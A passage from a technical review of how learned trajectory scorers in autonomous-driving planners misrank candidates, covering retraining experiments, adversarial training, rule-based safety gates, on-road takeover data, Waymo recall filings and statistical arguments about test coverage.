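Retraining a scorer can help explain its errors as well as reduce them. If it chooses better after engineers add the missing cases to its training data, the gap in the data was probably one cause. The comparison needs a control, because extra training of any kind may help. The candidate trajectories also have to stay the same, because a better generator can improve the planner's choice even if the scorer is no more accurate. Retuning STRIVE's planner, for example, changed both the candidates and the choice among them.

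### Training examples near the boundary

The experiment in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* meets both conditions. The researchers froze two planners, DiffusionDrive, which generates 20 candidate trajectories per scene, and MeanFuser, which generates eight, and trained only a new scorer for each. They suspected that the planners' own candidates gave a scorer too few examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a shift of a few centimetres can make a good trajectory fail.

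A program supplied such examples by altering the human driver's recorded trajectory. It either shifted the path sideways towards the edge of the drivable area or moved the car further along its path towards the vehicle ahead. Each kind of change produced up to four trajectories, one that narrowly passed the check and three that failed it by increasing amounts. For the vehicle ahead, the target gaps between the bumpers were 0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0 m, where a negative gap means contact.

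The control was the same scorer trained with an equal number of randomly sampled trajectories. The figures are extended PDM scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs.

| Planner | Own candidates only | With random samples | With boundary samples | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 89.71 | 89.72 | 90.05 | 95.87 |
| MeanFuser | 90.12 | 90.22 | 90.41 | 94.33 |

The planners proposed the same candidates in every test, so the gains came from better ranking. Sideways samples alone produced the full improvement in staying on the drivable area, and forward samples alone produced nearly all of DiffusionDrive's improvement in avoiding collisions. These results are good evidence that a lack of boundary examples had caused some of the errors.

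It had not caused most of them, since the boundary samples closed only 6% to 7% of the gap to the oracle. With MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the chosen trajectory collided or left the drivable area fell from 3.70% to 3.35%, about 42 fewer scenes out of 12,146. Collisions alone fell from 1.70% to 1.65%, a difference of about six scenes, which could easily be chance. Progress and lane keeping became slightly worse on both planners.

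Boundary samples add no new cut-ins, because the other cars still move as recorded. AdvSim's retraining of P3, described earlier, came closer to addressing the problem of rare traffic situations.

### When more failures or a ranking loss did not help

DriveSTA, the planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, uses far more altered trajectories. For each scene, a program stores 3,072 variations on the human's path and scores them by simulating them against the recorded traffic. In the real scenes, 49% of the variations get a perfect score and 34% get zero. The best variations are targets for the generator, and the scorer can train on all of them, including the failures.

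The researchers also tried a loss that trains the scorer directly on the order of pairs. For a candidate i whose true score J is higher than that of candidate j, the loss is proportional to

(Jᵢ − Jⱼ) × log(1 + exp(−(Ĵᵢ − Ĵⱼ)/0.05)),

where Ĵ is the predicted score. Suppose the true scores are 1 and 0. If the scorer puts the better candidate behind by 0.05, the expression equals 1.31. If it puts that candidate ahead by 0.05, the expression falls to 0.31.

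| Training scenes | Stored alternatives used by scorer | Pairwise loss | Selected PDM score | Choices scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | No | Yes | 94.53 | 2.03% |
| Real | Yes | Yes | 94.42 | 2.15% |
| Real | Yes | No | 94.76 | 1.86% |
| Real and synthetic | Yes | No | 94.83 | 1.81% |
| Real and synthetic | Yes | Yes | 95.09 | 1.65% |

The pairwise loss lowered the planner's score by 0.34 points when training used only real scenes, but raised it by 0.26 points when the researchers added 129,409 synthetic scenes. The oracle score barely changed in either case, so the differences came from which trajectories the scorer selected. One possible explanation is that the loss keeps pushing scores apart even when their order is already correct, which may distort the scorer's estimates unless the training scenes are varied enough. The researchers did not test this. They also ran each configuration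 only once and used the benchmark itself to pick the best checkpoint, so some of the difference may be chance.

Adding stored alternatives to the scorer's training didn't help either, and lowered the selected score by 0.11 in the one direct comparison. The scorer was already learning the true scores of the planner's own 64 candidates, and those candidates may be more useful for training than trajectories the planner would never propose.

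Another test supports this explanation. DriveSTA generates candidates and then refines them, with a separately trained scorer for each stage. Swapping the scorers lowered the score of the selected candidates by 0.56 points in the initial set and by 1.19 in the refined set. A scorer therefore needs training on the kind of candidates it will rank, and engineers may have to retrain it whenever they change the generator.

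Gains on recorded scenes also did not carry over to all closed-loop scenarios. On HUGSIM, DriveSTA scored 44.0 overall against DrivoR's 35.7, but only 25.3 against 32.5 on the "extreme" scenarios. The two planners differ in much more than their scorers, so this comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

### Using an imperfect scorer to improve the generator

A scorer can also help train the generator, but this may amplify the scorer's errors, because a generator that learns to produce trajectories the scorer rates highly will also learn to produce those it overrates.

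In CLOVER, Ang and colleagues limit this risk by alternating between two steps. They first calculate the current candidates' true scores and fit the scorer to those scores. They then use the scorer to pick promising trajectories from a frozen copy of the generator, and train the generator towards these with a penalty that keeps it close to the frozen copy.

They also prove when this will help. Let p be the share of the generator's candidates that are truly good, and q the share among those the scorer picks. If one round of training moves a fraction α of the generator's output towards the scorer's picks, with an error of at most η, the new share of good candidates is at least

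p + α(q − p) − η.

On NAVSIM, 35.4% of all candidates had a perfect true score, compared with 69.7% of those the scorer rated at 0.95 or higher. With invented values of α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the share of all candidates with a perfect true score would rise from 35.4% to at least 37.8%. The scorer can be wrong about some trajectories as long as its picks are better than the generator's average.

The measured advantage is weaker support than it seems, because the proof applies to one scene at a time and the two percentages pool candidates from 12,146 scenes. An easy scene has many perfect candidates and probably high ratings too, so part of the advantage may come from differences between easy and hard scenes. In a rare cut-in, the scorer's picks could be worse than average, and training on them would then make the generator worse.

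When Ang and colleagues updated the generator and scorer without alternating, the PDM score collapsed to below 10 out of 100. Training the generator without refitting the scorer gave 93.8 to 94.0, and the full procedure gave 94.5. Ranking regret fell from 0.0564 to 0.0495, but better ranking may not explain all of the improvement. The average number of candidates scoring below 0.5 also fell, from 9.1 to 6.8 out of 64, so the scorer had fewer poor candidates it could choose by mistake. On NavHard, a set of harder scenes, CLOVER scored 48.3, the same as DrivoR.

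### Inferring costs from passed and failed tests

Fischer, Werling and colleagues, in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, learn a cost function from test results instead of human demonstrations. They express each test as a number f, which is zero or positive if the vehicle passes. For a test of following distance, f might be the final gap minus the required gap. The program then looks for cost weights that maximise the sum, over all tests, of

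log(1 / (1 + exp(−f))).

This expression rewards fixing a failed test much more than improving one that already passes. Raising f from −3 to 0 adds 2.36 to the sum, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05. The planner therefore can't make up for a dangerous gap in one scene by keeping an unnecessarily large gap in another. The program repeatedly tries new weights, runs the planner through every test and increases the importance of the tests the planner still fails.

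In the earlier cut-in example, a single test that required braking would raise the weight on closeness from 0.05 to above 0.8. Any value above 0.8 would pass, so the test would not determine the exact weight.

Fischer and colleagues tried the method on cars following another vehicle. In simulation, the planner initially passed 47.5% of the training tests and 55% of a separate set. After learning, it passed every test in both sets. These tests came from a planner with the same form of cost function, so the researchers knew that suitable weights existed. They also trained a planner on six tests from three recorded scenes of real traffic, and it passed 24 of 30 tests from 15 other scenes.

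The tests checked following distance and speed, but not collisions or how the cost function ranked candidate trajectories. The cost function had at most six adjustable parameters, and the vehicle ahead never reacted. Trying random changes would be much harder with the millions of parameters in a neural scorer. Still, the method shows how engineers could use a failed scenario without asking a human to demonstrate the right response.

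### Retraining whole driving policies

Most adversarial training updates a complete driving policy, which often outputs steering and acceleration without ranking candidate trajectories. The results therefore provide little evidence about scorers, but they show whether training against one adversary helps against others.

*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) compares its adversaries with those of an earlier method, CAT. Both methods start with 32 predicted futures for a nearby vehicle. CAT picks the future that would have hit the ego vehicle earliest in the ego vehicle's recent drives, and the adversary follows it whatever the ego vehicle does. SEAL uses a network to pick a future that brings the vehicles close or forces the ego vehicle to change its behaviour. Shortly before the encounter, the adversary switches to a policy that reacts to the ego vehicle, using manoeuvres learned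 from simulated crashes and near misses.

The researchers trained policies on 400 recorded Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others, both unaltered and with adversaries from three methods, including one called GOOSE. They also used 100 recorded scenes with especially risky interactions. Each cell gives the percentages of drives that reached the destination, that crashed and that left the road. These are medians over four training runs, so they need not add up to 100.

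| Test scenes | Trained without adversary | Trained with CAT | Trained with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE adversaries | 41 / 37 / 23 | 35 / 27 / 39 | 44 / 27 / 27 |
| CAT adversaries | 32 / 46 / 22 | 32 / 32 / 40 | 42 / 32 / 24 |
| SEAL adversaries | 33 / 50 / 21 | 31 / 34 / 36 | 38 / 36 / 25 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 48 / 21 / 28 | 50 / 15 / 36 | 59 / 15 / 27 |
| Risky recorded scenes | 28 / 38 / 33 | 24 / 38 / 37 | 38 / 29 / 33 |

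Training with CAT reduced crashes against all three kinds of adversary, but the policy left the road much more often. Against CAT's own adversaries, it reached its destination no more often than a policy trained without adversaries. In the risky recorded scenes, training with CAT did not reduce crashes.

The gains from SEAL training held against the CAT and GOOSE adversaries, which were not used in training, and in the risky recorded scenes. Success required reaching the destination, so the policy could not have achieved these gains by standing still. But the policies were weak to begin with, and even after SEAL training, the policy succeeded in only 38% of the risky scenes, compared with 97% for replaying the human's drive.

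### An adversary that changes as the driver improves

*SEAL* and CAT have fixed rules for what counts as a good attack. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, whose adversary tries to lower the same total reward that the driving policy tries to raise. This includes penalties for leaving the road and for poor progress as well as for crashes. As with the guided diffusion models described earlier, the ideal adversary follows a trajectory with probability proportional to

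p(trajectory) × exp(−J/τ),

where p is a traffic prior, J is the ego vehicle's total reward and τ controls how strongly the adversary favours damaging trajectories.

To approach this ideal, the program generates several trajectories for the adversary and estimates J for each by comparing the trajectory with the ego vehicle's recent drives. It then trains the generator to prefer the more damaging trajectory in each pair. The estimates agreed with full simulation on 80% of pairs. As the driving policy improves, the preferences change and the adversary targets other weaknesses.

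The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them against several adversaries. The table gives average crash rates.

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 adversaries | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT adversaries | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE adversaries | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
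| Heuristic adversaries | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

ADV-0 training worked better than CAT training, even against CAT's own adversaries. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less without sacrificing progress, completing 71.0% of their routes on average, compared with 67.6% for CAT. Training took 5.9 hours, compared with 4.0 for CAT. However, all the tests used Waymo scenes in the same simulator, so only the attacks were unfamiliar.

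In a separate test on dangerous or unusual recorded scenes with reactive traffic, ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 83% for CAT.

The researchers also prove a lower bound on performance in real traffic, but it offers little practical assurance. The bound equals the policy's performance against the adversary minus a penalty for how much the adversary's behaviour differs from the traffic prior. With a common discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 140 × V × √D, where V is the largest possible total reward and D is that difference, measured as KL divergence. Once D exceeds about 0.0002, the bound is lower than the worst possible performance, even for a policy that performs perfectly against the adversary. The proof also assumes that the prior closely matches real traffic, which is doubtful for behaviour missing from the recordings.

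#### Fine-tuning a planner that scores candidates

One ADV-0 experiment is closer to the problem of misranking because the planner it fine-tunes, PlanTF, proposes several trajectories and scores them. Fine-tuning reduced PlanTF's crash rate, averaged over the five kinds of traffic, from 35.7% to 26.3%. The rate fell from 40.7% to 30.5% against SAGE adversaries, but only from 22.0% to 19.9% in recorded traffic. Fine-tuning can change both the candidate trajectories and their scores, so the lower crash rates do not show that the ranking improved.

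The effect on speed is also unclear. The penalty for deviating from 10 m/s grew by 19%, which the researchers attribute to more cautious driving. But the reward for forward progress rose by 16%, and a car can also deviate from 10 m/s by going faster. SMART, a second planner that builds its trajectory step by step, showed the same pattern.

### Removing dangerous candidates before scoring

Instead of retraining the scorer, engineers can put a rule-based safety filter in front of it, like the one in DriveIRL. The filter removes any candidate trajectory that it predicts would hit another road user, so the scorer can misrank only the trajectories that remain.

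*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) puts such a gate between two planners and a hand-written scorer. One planner is learned, and the other is the rule-based planner from which the PDM score takes its name. At each step, each planner proposes a trajectory. The gate projects all other road users forward at their current velocity and rejects a trajectory if the ego vehicle would cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

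They tested the system in 1,118 closed-loop scenarios with reactive traffic.

| System | At-fault collisions | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner with its original check | 25 | 92.18 |
| Learned planner with its original check | 25 | 92.96 |
| Rule-based planner with the new gate | 17 | 92.37 |
| Learned planner with the new gate | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, no gate | 40 | 92.82 |
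| Both planners with the new gate | 16 | 94.18 |

The drop from 40 to 16 overstates the benefit over existing practice, because the system without a gate also lacked the planners' original safety checks. The drop from 25 to 15 or 17 is a better comparison, but it still combines two changes, since the new gate works at all speeds, not just below 5 m/s, and brakes about twice as hard. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

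The gate used the emergency brake in only 0.12% of time steps. When it rejected one planner's trajectory, the other planner usually had an acceptable one. Using both planners improved the overall score but did not reduce collisions further.

A gate cannot produce a good trajectory if neither planner proposes one. In a separate test of unusual situations, the system scored about 18 out of 100 at construction zones, no better than the planners on their own.

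### When the gate's predictions are wrong

Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions. They attribute ten to flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash, and say the benchmark wrongly counted two more as the ego vehicle's fault. The other four resulted from perception noise or the assumption that road users keep their current velocity.

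That assumption can cause the gate to accept a dangerous trajectory. In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian is standing half a metre from the car's path, and the planner can either continue at 10 m/s or slow to 5 m/s. The gate predicts that the pedestrian will stay still, so it accepts both candidates. The scorer prefers the faster one because it makes more progress.

When the car is 5 m away, the pedestrian steps out at 1.5 m/s. The gate now detects the danger and brakes at 8 m/s², but a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 6.25 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s. A car travelling at 5 m/s would have stopped in 1.6 m. The gate worked as designed, but the outcome depended on how the scorer had ranked two candidates that both looked safe.

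A wrong assumption about the road surface can have the same effect. With a two-second horizon, the gate first rejects a trajectory toward a stationary obstacle when the car is two seconds away from it. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop in time from any speed up to 32 m/s. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 16 m/s, or about 58 km/h.

A learned forecast could replace the constant-velocity rule, but one trained on ordinary traffic may also fail to predict a rare cut-in. If the scorer uses the same forecast, both the scorer and the gate will fail to account for the cut-in. Engineers could instead design the gate to allow for the possibility that any pedestrian might step out. The gate would reject the faster candidate in the example, but would also slow the car beside every pavement with people on it.

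## Evidence from test tracks and public roads

The safety gate in the last section ran only in simulation. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, tested a similar filter on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over.

### DriveIRL and TreeIRL in Las Vegas

DriveIRL's filter assumes that every other vehicle suddenly brakes at 3.5 m/s² and that the ego vehicle follows a candidate trajectory for one second, then brakes at 2.5 m/s². The filter removes the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 m.

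In closed-loop replay, Phan-Minh and colleagues measured a collision score of 0.003 without the filter and 0.001 with it. On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 miles with no such takeovers. These drives are very little evidence that the filter helps, because even if it had no effect, a drive that long would have no such takeovers about one time in five.

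Tomov and colleagues later collected much more data while testing TreeIRL. Its search tries five changes in acceleration at each half-second step, simulates the results up to eight seconds ahead, and concentrates on the most promising sequences. After 400 rounds, it passes 100 candidate trajectories to a learned scorer like DriveIRL's. The team also tested the search without the scorer. The four planners in the study drove 536 miles in total, and TreeIRL accounted for half of that distance.

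| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | Search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions, 7,051 recorded scenes | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At-fault collisions, 134 difficult cut-ins | 34% | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Front collisions, 717 full-system simulations | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Miles on public roads | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |

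The takeover counts are calculated from the miles per takeover.

The two versions of DriveIRL share a generator and a scorer, so comparing them gives some evidence about how the scorer ranks trajectories. The filter eliminated about 24 collisions in the difficult cut-ins. If the car avoided these by following one of the remaining candidates, then without the filter the scorer had preferred a dangerous trajectory to a safer one in the same set. But this may have happened because of wrong predictions about the other cars, and Tomov and colleagues did not simulate the rejected candidates to find out.

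On the road, the filter reduced takeovers involving the vehicle ahead from 25 to 1 and those involving cut-ins from 12 to 2, even though the car drove farther with it. It made less difference at traffic lights, which its check of the vehicle ahead does not cover. The test team also recorded overly slow driving more often with the filter, every 2.8 miles compared with every 5.9 miles without it.

TreeIRL drove about 12 times as far per takeover as unfiltered DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues describe its safety as close to two orders of magnitude better, but that is true only of takeovers involving the vehicle ahead. TreeIRL had none of these in 268 miles, while DriveIRL had one every 2.6 miles. Neither improvement can be attributed entirely to better ranking, because TreeIRL also used a different generator and different software for smoothing the chosen trajectory.

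The search-only planner is a better comparison for judging the scorer because it used the same search and smoothing software. Adding the scorer increased the distance per takeover from 7.7 to 17.9 miles. A scorer trained on human driving can evidently be useful when a search has already found mostly sensible candidates.

The simulations gave little indication of how much the planners would differ on the road. One reason is that safety drivers sometimes take over when no crash would have followed. Tomov and colleagues found this for a substantial number of takeovers when they re-simulated them. Safety drivers may also intervene sooner with a planner they distrust. The takeover rates therefore measure how safe the driving seemed to the people in the car. The distances driven are far too short to estimate a crash rate.

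### Using takeovers to train a scorer

A driver's takeover suggests that the planner made a bad choice, so driving logs can supply training labels without manual annotation. But drivers sometimes take over too late, or when the planner was doing nothing wrong. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to account for both problems.

The study used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The planner in these cars proposes 32 six-second trajectories and follows the one with the highest confidence. For each takeover, the car saved data from the 30 seconds before and after it.

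A recording that starts shortly before a takeover contains the planner's driving followed by the human's correction. Copying it would teach the planner to respond as late as the human did. Ren and colleagues therefore created five versions in which the correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. In one scene, this made the car steer around a street cleaner sooner. In others, the shifted path left the road, so they also included the planner's 32 trajectories and three random variations of each.

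They then trained a new scorer to rank all these candidates. In ordinary driving, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory. In the six seconds before a takeover, that preference counts for only a tenth as much, and the training adds a penalty of

log(1 + exp(s − m)),

where s is the recorded trajectory's score and m is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. If the recorded trajectory scores 2 points above that average, the penalty is 2.13. If it scores 2 points below, the penalty is 0.13. The training therefore lowers the score of driving that led to a takeover without declaring any particular alternative correct.

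The new scorer picks better examples for retraining the planner and does not run in the car. It replaces the recorded trajectory only when another candidate scores clearly higher, which happened in about a third of the moments before takeovers.

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained planner in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, with the surrounding traffic replayed. The planner passed automated checks, mainly for collisions, in 81.6% of scenes, compared with 70.9% before retraining and 75.3% after imitating the recordings. In cut-ins, imitation lowered the pass rate from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the new method raised it to 92.7%.

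In a further comparison, the success rate depended on how the labels were used. It was 77.2% without the penalty, 76.3% when the recorded trajectory was treated as the better choice, and 81.4% when that trajectory was penalised. These figures do not isolate misranking, because retraining also changed the planner's candidates. The study did not test the retrained planner on the road.

Takeovers are also imperfect labels for dangerous choices. Nearly 36% of those in the raw logs concerned navigation, such as missing a turn, yet the training penalises these the same way as a near-collision. A takeover doesn't show whether the planner had a safer candidate, since the car never drove the alternatives.

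The most serious gap is that drivers may not notice a dangerous choice by the planner when nothing happens, and so may not intervene. The recording then enters the training data as good driving. A test built only from takeovers cannot detect this survivorship bias, which was described earlier. Driverless cars don't produce takeover labels because nobody is at the wheel.

### Repeating simulated failures on a test track

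A failure found in simulation may be an artifact of the simulator. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked for this using a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a test site in California.

They first built a detailed digital copy of the site. In the simulated scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 m directly ahead of that centre is almost touching the car.

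Fremont and colleagues tested the open-source driving software Apollo in 1,294 simulated cases, about 2% of which were unsafe. They chose seven cases to repeat on the track with the same software.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures recurred in five of the eight runs (62.5%), and one of those five ended in a collision. Both failing cases recurred at least once. The difference between the unsafe and safe cases is unlikely to be due to chance, but the recurrence rate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 24% to 91%, and the runs repeated only two situations.

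Some failures may not have recurred because the track runs did not match the simulation exactly. For example, the equipment could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. Results varied widely even between runs of the same case, and in one case the closest distance ranged from 3 to 14 m. The work was also slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for around 25 runs.

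The researchers then used the car's logs to look for the causes of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, the perception system had lost the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers attributed the other four to planning, because the car kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. A bad ranking of trajectories could cause this behaviour, but so could changing predictions, and the study did not compare the costs of the available trajectories.

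Neither Feng and colleagues' track tests nor the pedestrian-dummy trials provide another recurrence rate, because neither repeated failures found in simulation.

### Robotaxi recalls and investigations

Recall documents describe failures that reached public roads. In the US, manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, and the descriptions below come from Waymo's filings.

Waymo's account of its school-bus recall comes closest to describing a wrong order of priorities. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software moved them because they might have been blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and updated the software in 3,067 vehicles so that it would no longer prioritize moving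 out of the way over staying stopped.

Prediction also played a part. The software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, but the problem appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions caused the software to classify the car as blocking the bus. Correct predictions would have hidden the wrong priority without fixing it, because a car should wait for a school bus with its stop arm out even if the car is blocking the bus.

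The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the update. The update may have been inadequate, or the incidents may have had other causes. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining similar incidents in Austin and has not yet determined a probable cause.

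The cause is less clear in a July 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation suggests a ranking error and the second a perception error. According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. The software update changed both recognition and priorities, so it does not identify the cause either.

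In a third case, perception worked at least in part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Stopping would have been safer, so the software plausibly made a wrong choice, but it may instead have misjudged the water's depth. The filing leaves the field for the cause blank. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and conditions with a high risk of flooding, which does not show how the software weighs its options.

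Other filings suggest problems outside trajectory ranking. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in 2025 because they could wrongly predict the movement of a car that approached slowly from the side and stopped, according to the summary in *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025).

None of Waymo's three filings identifies the car's candidate trajectories or specifies whether a learned function scored them. The school-bus filing is good evidence that a deployed system's priorities were in the wrong order, but the error could have been in a hand-written rule.

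### Waymo's modelled human driver

Investigators also have to decide whether the car could have chosen better. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Investigators can judge a case like this by simulating what a careful human driver would have done.

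Waymo has used such a model, called NIEON, for several years. It represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, and mainly predicts when that driver would react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts started by another road user, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk. These were simulations by a Waymo team, so they only estimate what the software would have done in the real crashes.

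In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with researchers at TU Delft. ReD also models whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. It continually updates its estimates of what other road users intend, and it can slow down early when a situation looks risky. Because ReD needs no human annotation, Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

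The underlying theory, active inference, treats driving as an attempt to avoid surprising outcomes. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a model of this kind in which the driver, like a human driver, perceives an approaching object through the growth of its image and reacts only after accumulating enough evidence of danger. The study tested the model in three quite different scenarios, which is a narrow basis for a general standard. Waymo's announcement gives no results comparing ReD with the company's own software.

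ReD could assess avoidability in adversarial scenarios better than STRIVE's solution search or the driver model that Xiao and colleagues used, because ReD must act on what it can observe and can steer freely. Waymo has released research code for ReD under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine a standard that Waymo uses to assess itself.

Like the earlier methods, ReD does not show whether the planner had a safe candidate trajectory. Software can react faster than a person, so the planner may have had one even in a scenario where ReD would crash.

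## How coverage of rare events is argued

A driver model such as ReD can help judge whether a particular crash was avoidable. Before releasing a vehicle, developers also have to argue that testing has enough coverage, meaning it has reached a large enough share of the relevant situations, measured by kind or by probability. Nearly all these arguments concern crashes or other visible failures rather than misrankings.

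### Miles without a failure

The simplest argument needs no list of situations. Suppose each of N independent trials fails with probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After N trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. If the rate were higher, such a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

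Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

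A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles.

The rates of less serious events are much easier to bound. The human rate of reported injuries is 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to bound a driving system's rate at that level. But a low injury rate does not establish a low death rate, because injury crashes and fatal crashes may have different causes.

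The 3/N rule also assumes that the trials are independent and the failure rate stays constant. Software updates can break the second assumption, as when Waymo's school-bus problem appeared after an update. The first can break because cars that share software can fail together. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman considers a power cut that puts out all the traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope, 20 are in trouble at the same moment. Miles driven with working traffic lights contain little information about that event, however many cars drove them.

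An average rate can also hide danger concentrated in rare situations. Koopman argued in a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that risk hot-spots and negligent driving matter in addition to the net failure rate. A fleet could meet the fatality target overall and still be unacceptably dangerous around school buses, where it drives only a tiny share of its miles.

### Catalogues of scenarios

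Many developers therefore list scenario types, such as cut-ins and unprotected left turns, and test each one at various speeds and distances. The list grows quickly. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows that n independent yes-or-no features, such as whether there is oncoming traffic, define 2ⁿ classes, so three features give 8 classes and twenty give about a million. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking on a single-lane road, but a long list usually stays long after they are excluded.

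Each class of scenario also contains a range of numerical values. If a cut-in is described by six quantities with ten levels each, testing every combination takes a million simulations, or about 12 days of computing at one second per simulation. Adding two more quantities, such as road friction and the driver's reaction time, would raise that to more than three years.

Completing this grid would still leave gaps between the levels, and few grids are fine enough to catch a failure that depends on a few centimetres, as in Rao and colleagues' stopping scene. It would also provide no information about types missing from the list. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives the extreme example of a database whose only categories are "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which can easily reach 100% coverage.

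Coverage of a planner's code has a similar limitation. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo by combining the planner's transitions between driving situations with 32 behaviours of other vehicles. They ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. The tests reached 83.63% of the planner's functions and 63.22% of its decision branches. Measuring code coverage helps to find untested rules in a hand-written planner. However, a neural scorer runs essentially the same code whether or not it ranks the candidates correctly, so a single scene could give nearly full code coverage.

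The number that a safety argument needs is different. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario as

θ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx.

Here x is a fully specified scenario, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how often it occurs in operation. A coverage percentage depends on which scenarios the testers ran but does not include Op, and it can be 100% whatever the value of θ. Testers can estimate θ from a catalogue of scenario types if they know how common each type is and sample realistically within each one, but they also have to allow for the types the catalogue leaves out.

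Because nobody knows the distribution Op exactly, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) estimates it from limited data and reports its mismatch with the test suite as a range instead of a single number. The range reflects uncertainty about the features in the model, but not about features that nobody recorded.

### Estimating what the catalogue lacks

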